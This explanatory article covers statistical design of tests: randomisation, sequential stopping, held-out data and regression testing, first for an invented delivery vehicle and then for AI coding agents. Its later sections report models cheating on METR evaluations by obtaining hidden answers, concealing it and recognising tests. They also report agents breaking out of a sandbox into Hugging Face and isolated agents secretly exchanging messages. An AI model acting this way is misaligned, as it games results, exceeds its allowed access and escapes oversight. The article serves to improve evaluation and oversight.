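Suppose the team compares the stopping distances of two software versions over four days, and track wear lengthens every stop by another 0.5 m each day. If the team tests the old version on the first two days and the new one on the last two, the new version will appear to need 1 m more to stop on average, even if both brake equally well.

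Random order makes such a pattern unlikely. The team lists all the planned trials, has a computer shuffle the list, and runs the trials in the shuffled order. The wear then affects both versions about equally on average, though in a small test one version may still get more of the late trials by chance.

Blocking controls for a known source of variation. The team treats each day as a block, runs equal numbers of trials of both versions in it, and compares the versions within each day, so the difference between days cancels out. Blocking helps only with causes that someone has thought of, so the team should also randomise the order of trials within each block.

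Since the crew can't wet or dry the track between trials, the team could divide the test into eight half-day sessions, choose four at random to be wet, and randomize the order of the other test conditions within each session. Statisticians call this a split-plot design. With 20 trials a session, the team has 160 trials for studying speed but only eight sessions for studying the road surface. An unusually cold session would affect all 20 of its trials. DOT&E wants plans to note blocking and split-plot designs because standard designs assume that testers can run the trials in any order.

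### Sequential tests

If the vehicle hits the dummy in the first three trials, nobody wants to run the remaining 90. Stopping early is legitimate if the team has written a rule for it in advance. Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed the best-known kind of rule during the Second World War. To decide whether the vehicle fails 5% of the time, which the company would accept for an early prototype, or 15%, which it wouldn't, the team could proceed like this:

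1. Set the chance of a wrong decision at about 5% in either case.
2. Start a running score at zero.
3. After each failure, add 1.099, which is ln(0.15/0.05).
4. After each success, subtract 0.111, because ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.111.
5. Reject the prototype if the score reaches +2.94, accept it if the score reaches −2.94, and otherwise run another trial.

The limits come from the chosen error rate, since ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The test ends after three trials if all three fail, and after 27 if all 27 succeed. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs roughly 90 trials. The sequential test takes about 50 on average if the failure rate is 5% and about 40 if it is 15%. If the rate is somewhere between the two, the test can take much longer, so the team should set a maximum number of trials and decide what happens if the test reaches it.

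Without such a rule, early stopping produces false results. A team that compares two identical versions with an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as the difference looks significant, will find a false difference about 14% of the time. Restarting the count after each failure is worse, because a vehicle that fails 1% of the time will eventually complete 299 clean trials in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average. A developer who blames each failure on a "setup problem" and restarts can eventually pass any vehicle.

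### How much should earlier results count?

Suppose version 4.1 of the vehicle's software completed 400 trials without a failure, and version 4.2 has now completed 100. Treating these as 500 trials of one system would give the earlier trials too much weight, but ignoring them would waste 100 hours of track time.

Bayesian statistics offers a way to count them in part. The team assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities with each result. If it starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and counts each earlier trial as a fraction *w* of a new one, the probability that the rate is below 1% becomes:

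1 − 0.99^(100 + 400*w* + 1)

With *w* = 0 this is 64%, with *w* = 0.5 it is 95%, and with *w* = 1 it is 99%. If the company requires 95%, the result depends entirely on *w*, which the 500 trials cannot determine.

People who favour giving earlier data a high weight can point out that the brakes and tyres haven't changed, and that ignoring what engineers already know about the vehicle discards evidence. Opponents can reply that one changed line of code can affect every case, and that the earlier data often comes from people who gain from approval. The disagreement is partly about statistics, but mostly about whether version 4.2 is the same system in the respects that matter. For example, earlier stopping distances deserve a high weight if nobody has touched the brakes, while earlier detection results deserve little if the developers have retrained the camera software.

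The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, tells testers to make the most of "all relevant data", including results from contractors and earlier stages, but it doesn't set a weight for those data. A reasonable practice is to choose *w* before the new trials, give the reason, and report the result with *w* = 0 beside it. The person making the decision can then see whether approval depends on the old data.

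### The written plan

Before the first trial, the team writes down everything it might be tempted to change after seeing the results. For the invented vehicle, the plan could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Software 4.2, with the map and tyre condition specified |
| Test cases | 628 encounters drawn at random from a year of delivery records, with exact values |
| Pass criterion | No contact in a trial; at most two failures overall |
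| Exclusions | Trials in which the dummy starts more than 0.2 seconds late |
| Analysis | Failure rate with a 95% upper limit; braking by the safety driver counts as a failure |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 628 valid trials, or at the third failure |
| Changes | Only the head of safety can approve them, with the date, the reason and the results known at the time |

The rule for excluding trials needs the most care. Suppose the vehicle fails five trials. The team then watches the recordings, decides that the dummy moved oddly in three of them, and excludes those three, so the vehicle passes. The dummy may have moved oddly, but it may have done so just as often in the successful trials, which nobody reviewed. The team should apply the rule to every trial, and the person who applies it shouldn't know the trial's outcome.

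Some decisions can't be reduced to a number such as 0.2 seconds. Teoh and colleagues had to judge from accounts of crashes whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The three researchers accepted a classification if two of them agreed, and discussed the remaining cases until all three did. The classifications still depend on judgement, but readers know how the researchers reached them.

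### Test data that developers never see

Developers who know the test cases can improve the score without improving the vehicle, even if they are honest. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 100 cases, each version has a true failure rate of 5%, and chance decides which cases it fails. There is a 53% probability that at least one version will fail no more than once. If the developers choose that version and report its score, they will claim a failure rate of 1% or less, but the version would still fail about 5% of new cases.

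The Defense Department's manual handles this by dividing the data into four sets. Developers train the model on one and tune it on another. They share a third, the test set, with the testers so that both can check the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It must share no examples with the other three, represent real operations, and include unfamiliar and faulty inputs as well as familiar ones.

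The manual does give testers access to the training data and technical details of the model, which they need to check that their own examples are new. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data as one sign of whether a test is adequate.

The secrecy can't be complete, because developers need to know what went wrong before they can repair it. Once the delivery team has shown them the recording of a failed trial, that case is no longer independent, and the team should move it to the shared set and write a replacement. The manual also lists expanding the independent set over time as an optional part of testing. On the track, the team could publish the ranges of speed and distance but keep secret the exact cases and details such as the colour of the van.

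The manual's procedures focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The manual says it doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) or generative AI.

### What to rerun after an update

An update leaves some results standing and undermines others. In the invented example:

| Change | What the team can probably keep | What it should rerun |
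|---|---|---|
| New parcel-tracking screen | All driving results, if the driving software is identical | A few trials to confirm that nothing else changed |
| New brake controller | Detection results | Stopping distances, cases near the boundary, validation of the simulated brakes |
| Retrained camera software | Stopping distances once braking has begun | Detection in every condition, a new random sample of encounters |
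| Service in a new city | Failure rates for conditions found in both cities | Any new conditions; the overall rate, with new weights |

Retrained software is the hardest case because the team has no list of what changed. The manual points out that training on the same data more than once can produce different models. The team therefore can't assume that a small addition to the training data has had a small effect.

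Regression testing means rerunning old cases to check that an update hasn't broken anything. If both versions are run on the same 500 simulated cases, the team can concentrate on the cases where the outcomes differ. Suppose the new version fails 12 of 15 such cases and the old one fails the other three. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3.5% of the time. But old cases can't show that the new version has the same failure rate on the street, especially if the developers have been working on those cases for months.

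The manual requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. It also calls for testers to automate regression tests as far as possible and to watch for drift, a gradual change in the data the system receives. Plans must describe how changes in performance relate to earlier tests, but the people writing the plans choose the number of new trials. Running 299 track trials per version would be a serious problem for a company that updates its software weekly, because they would take 75 hours every week. The company can release fewer versions, move more trials into a validated simulator, or accept weaker evidence for each release, and the plan should state which option the company has chosen.

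### Does a fixed plan prevent learning?

Suppose that on the second day the vehicle brakes late whenever the sun is low, but the plan doesn't mention the angle of the sun. A team that follows the plan exactly will spend the rest of the week collecting results it no longer cares about. Testers of a new kind of system should expect this to happen often.

Planning in stages is part of the answer. DOT&E asks for more detail at each of the three main decision points of a military programme. The initial plan needs goals, measures and a preliminary list of parameters. The next refines the parameters and their levels. Only the last needs complete designs for the main operational test, with an analysis plan that supports the power calculations. It must also explain how earlier results have shaped it. The team can therefore learn a lot between stages, when changes do the least damage to the statistics.

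If something unexpected happens within a stage, the team can amend the plan and record the amendment. In the low-sun case, it would finish or stop the original test under that test's own rule, report those results as planned, and add a separate set of trials with the sun at different heights. The trials that showed late braking prompted the change, so they are exploratory and shouldn't also count as confirmation. If continuing could hurt somebody, the crew stops at once, regardless of the plan.

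Some amendments do harm even when they are recorded. Moving a session because the track has flooded is unrelated to the results, but raising the permitted number of failures from two to three after the third failure is a response to them, even if the head of safety approves it. An outsider can tell which kind an amendment is from its date and the list of results known at the time. A team that amends its plan 30 times may have done very good engineering, but it was still exploring, and it needs a new plan and new trials before it can claim to have confirmed anything.

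## How does the method apply to AI agents that act through software?

An AI agent is a language model that can read files, write and run programs, and use the results to choose its next step. The invented delivery company might want an agent to repair faults in its route-planning program, and it would have to decide whether a programmer needs to check every repair. The team can design this test with the same chain of steps as the vehicle test:

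| Part of the test | Delivery vehicle | Route-planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | A pedestrian steps out at an exact speed and distance | A particular fault to repair |
| Parameters | Speed, distance, light | Wording of the prompt, tools, time limit, token limit, surrounding software |
| Model of the world | Driving simulator | Sandbox, a closed-off computer with a copy of the program |
| Pass criterion | No contact | Grader, usually a program that runs checks on the repaired code |

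Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If an agent runs out of tokens halfway through a repair, the failure may show only that the task was impossible within the token limit. The same is true of a vehicle that fails to stop from 50 km/h within 10 m.

The surrounding software, or scaffold, passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. If the company is buying a finished product, the scaffold is part of the system under test and should stay fixed. If the company is comparing two models, it should try several scaffolds, because one that happens to suit a particular model could determine the result.

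*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs such tests. Its staff use a small set of development tasks to choose and adjust a scaffold, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but in practice an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people must review suspicious runs.

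Even with such cheap trials, the number of combinations grows quickly. Three prompts, three token limits, two sets of tools and two scaffolds make 36 combinations, or 36,000 runs at METR's scale. A covering array could include every pair of settings in nine of those combinations.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability as a length of task. METR calculates it in four steps:

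1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If two people finish in 1 hour and 4 hours, it counts as a 2-hour task.
2. The agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains. It can be written as:

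chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, 50% for a 2-hour task and 20% for an 8-hour task.

The time horizon shows how performance varies with one condition, task length, within METR's set of tasks. It doesn't show how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours may take an agent much less. The time horizon also doesn't show how often an agent will fail on a particular company's work, because METR didn't sample that work. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ greatly in other fields.

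A 2-hour horizon also does not mean that the agent has an even chance at every 2-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, then by the earlier formula for repeated trials, six runs of one task give only about as much information as 1.4 runs of different tasks.

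The human times are uncertain too. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project. METR therefore thinks its times are probably too long for an expert, and compares its testers to new employees or freelancers. Leaving out failed attempts, however, makes the times too short. If three people give up on a task and a fourth finishes it in 2 hours, it counts as a 2-hour task, although most people couldn't do it.

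The time a person needs for a task is also an uneven predictor of how difficult it is for an AI agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising an agent's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens forecasts that treat every doubling of the horizon as an equal step.

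### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, testers need both shorter and longer tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). None takes people more than 30 hours, according to METR's March analysis of the method's uncertainties (METR, 2026).

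The suite soon had too few hard tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence about the limit of its ability. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

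Suppose an agent completes 80% of 16-hour tasks and the team has no tasks longer than that. The formula gives a 50% horizon of 64 hours if *k* is 1, but 256 hours if *k* is 0.5. The team has to estimate *k* from shorter tasks, and a few failures on very easy ones can flatten the whole curve. METR found in March that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

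On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title continues with the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review.

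In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are closer to a researcher's work, but a simple program can't score them. Expert judges cost more and may disagree, so the team should have several of them score the same work without knowing whether a person or a model produced it.

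### From test tasks to real work

A sandbox needs validation as much as a driving simulator does, and the natural check is to compare results on test tasks with results on real ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

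These agents were still below 50% on 2-to-4-hour tasks in October, eight months after the release of a model with a 12-hour horizon in METR's suite. The results come from different models and methods, so the comparison is rough. But the gap is large, and Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is growing. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them.

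In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers. He cites differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself has listed. Few of the tasks have penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource, and none involves other agents. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

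The evidence supports these critics more on how well agents perform than on whether they are improving. OpenAI's success rates on real tasks at least doubled in seven months, so progress isn't confined to test suites. But the delivery company shouldn't expect an agent with a 12-hour horizon to complete half of the company's 12-hour repairs. To predict how many it would complete, the company would need to run the agent on a random sample of its own past faults.

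The company would also have to report results by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An equal mix of the two would give a success rate of 52%. If monitoring made up 80% of the mix, the rate would be 68%, even if the agents hadn't improved.

A decision about cost needs a different measure. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

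Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR recorded the size of each gain instead of only pass or fail, so it could also check whether small gains were real. It found that the gains of two older models were random noise. One contest is a narrow basis for conclusions about research in general, and METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain.

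### When the rule on cheating decides the answer

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. For example, the model sometimes obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

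| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The team testing the delivery vehicle faced a similar choice over the trials in which the safety driver braked first. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show what it would have done without the shortcut. Counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out. Excluding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that provide most of the information about a strong agent.

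The delivery company wants working repairs, so it should count cheating as failure. It might even count cheating as worse than an ordinary failure, since a programmer is more likely to notice a missing repair than one that only appears to work. Someone worried about what the model could do at its best has a different question, and 11.3 hours could be falsely reassuring. To answer that question, the team should close the loophole and run the task again. It should report both sets of results, because the task without the loophole is a new test case.

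METR's usual rule also depends on detecting cheating. Its staff search for suspicious runs by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people review the flagged runs. Any cheating they miss counts as success. METR believes the wording of the prompt can change how often a model cheats, so a team could include a parameter for whether the prompt states the rules clearly. If cheating fell sharply when the rules were explicit, unclear instructions may have caused some of it.

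METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Tests that reject correct answers

A grader can also be wrong when the agent follows every rule. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. The agent changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published this version of the benchmark in 2024, but in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) it recommended that developers stop relying on it.

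OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. It found flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular function names that the instructions didn't mention. In 18.8%, they checked for unrelated features. (Whale Alert names the model as GPT-5.2, while Useful Machines, a site about AI products, names the older o3.)

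In the invented example, a fault report might ask the agent to add a function that returns the next delivery address. The agent writes a working function called "next_address", but the grader checks for "get_next_stop" and records a failure, which is a simple case of the oracle problem.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full set of 500. An audit of failures also can't find tests that accept wrong answers, because those tasks are recorded as passes, so the delivery team should also check a random sample of passes. Before the trials, the team could ask several programmers to solve each task independently, then confirm that the grader accepts all their correct solutions and rejects deliberately broken ones.

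The audit also found that several companies' models could reproduce the exact original repairs, which suggests that the repairs were in their training data. Leaked answers raise an agent's score, but they don't reliably offset the faulty tests that lower it. A model that has memorised the original repair may even pass a faulty test, because the repair contains the function name that the instructions left out.

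OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place and has since audited that benchmark for similar flaws. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise could come from better models, leaked answers or both. A team can tell these causes apart only with tasks that the models can't have seen, such as faults that its own programmers found last week.

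### Where the sandbox ends

A driving simulator can't injure anybody, but a sandbox may be a real computer with a connection to other real computers. The boundary, meaning everything the agent is able to reach, is therefore a parameter that affects both the results and the risk:

| What the agent can reach | What the team can learn | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sandbox | How it works with the material supplied | Results may not hold where it needs outside services |
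| Imitations of outside services | How it uses services that behave like the imitations | Unrealistic imitations may reveal that this is a test |
| A few real services, with their owners' consent | How it uses those services | Mistakes can damage them |
| The open internet | How it works with almost everything available | It can harm strangers or look up the answers |

Designers can also get the boundary wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In other tests that year, agents reached outside organisations because people had misconfigured the test environment.

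If a misconfigured test presents a real company's computer as a practice target, an agent that attacks it may be following its instructions, and the fault is in the team's model of the world. But if the agent gets around a working restriction, its behaviour is a test result. The team shouldn't discard that run as a setup problem, because it may contain the most important observation in the test.

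METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. This is a statistical problem as well as a security problem, because if agents can share what they learn, their runs aren't independent, and 1,200 runs may contain far less information than 1,200 independent runs would.

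OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the incident. It also reports that documented work on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew faster after its response to the incident. A pause and extra staff give a company time to repair its tests, but they don't show that the repaired boundary works.

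The delivery team can test the sandbox boundary directly. Before the agent's first run and after every change to the sandbox, a person should try to reach a harmless outside computer from inside it and confirm that the attempt fails. The team should also give the agent passwords that work nowhere else, record every attempted outside connection on a separate machine, and have someone ready to stop the test. The written plan needs a pass criterion for the boundary, such as no attempted connections outside the permitted list, so that an agent fails if it repairs the fault but breaks that rule.

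### When the agent recognises the test

A language model may respond to signs that it is in a test, such as an unusually tidy set of files or a company that doesn't exist, whereas the delivery vehicle's tyres grip a wet track the same way whether or not they are being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more plausible that the model behaved differently as a result, but doesn't prove that it did.

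Suppose the route-planning agent breaks a rule in 5% of runs when it shows no sign of recognising a test and in 0.5% when it does. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the team will measure:

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

In real use, where the agent rarely has reason to suspect a test, the rate would be close to 5%. The error could also be in the opposite direction if an agent takes more liberties in a test because it treats the situation as unreal.

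The team could estimate the 5% from runs in which the agent doesn't mention a test, but an agent may recognise a test without writing that down. Those runs may also differ in other ways, for example because the easier tasks look more artificial. A better approach is to vary the signs on purpose, by giving the agent the same fault once in an obviously artificial project and once in a copy of the company's real one, and comparing the results. If the agent breaks rules more often in the realistic version, that is evidence that the artificial version understates the problem. If there is no difference, the agent may have recognised both as tests.

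Whether an agent can recognise a test matters most for questions about what it tends to do, such as whether it follows rules when nobody is checking. Questions about ability are less affected, because recognising a test doesn't enable an agent to complete a task that is beyond it. The agent could still perform below its ability, so a poor score is weaker evidence of inability for an agent than for a brake.

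METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. It added that a future model with much less visible misbehaviour could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Both judgements are reasonable, and together they mean that a low rate of misbehaviour can't by itself show that a model is safe. The team also needs to know how the developers trained the model. METR credits OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, because such training would encourage it to hide its intentions there. METR says that outsiders can't check for learned evasion through ordinary pre-release testing, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

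Evidence from real use can help because the agent's surroundings are real. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model and found incidents that it shared with METR. The delivery company could similarly let the agent propose repairs for several months, with programmers approving each one, and compare how often it breaks rules with how often it did so in the sandbox. The agent may notice the monitoring too, so the company should keep checking a random sample of repairs after it stops reviewing them all.

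### What military guidance covers

US military guidance on testing AI largely does not cover such agents. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Language-model agents usually fall under both exclusions, because they generate text and code, and developers often train them with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score.

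The exclusion still stood in July 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries up to that month, lists the manual under its original date of 9 December 2024, with no later change. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion guide for tests during development, also leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to future editions.

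The gap has a practical cause. In supervised learning, testers can compare each output with a known correct answer, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to repair one fault, and most of those steps have no single correct answer. A team can score the finished repair, but the repair may not show that the agent took a harmful action along the way.

Parts of the guidance still apply well to agents. The manual tells testers to examine a model together with the components around it, which for an agent means its scaffold and tools. It also requires them to evaluate the consequences of possible errors and to look for behaviour that emerges only in operation. The guidebook advises developers to involve testers from the start and to make sure each requirement is testable in practice. Unlike "repairs faults safely", the requirement "changes no file outside the route-planning program" would be testable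 for the route-planning agent, provided the sandbox records every change, including any the agent later reverses.
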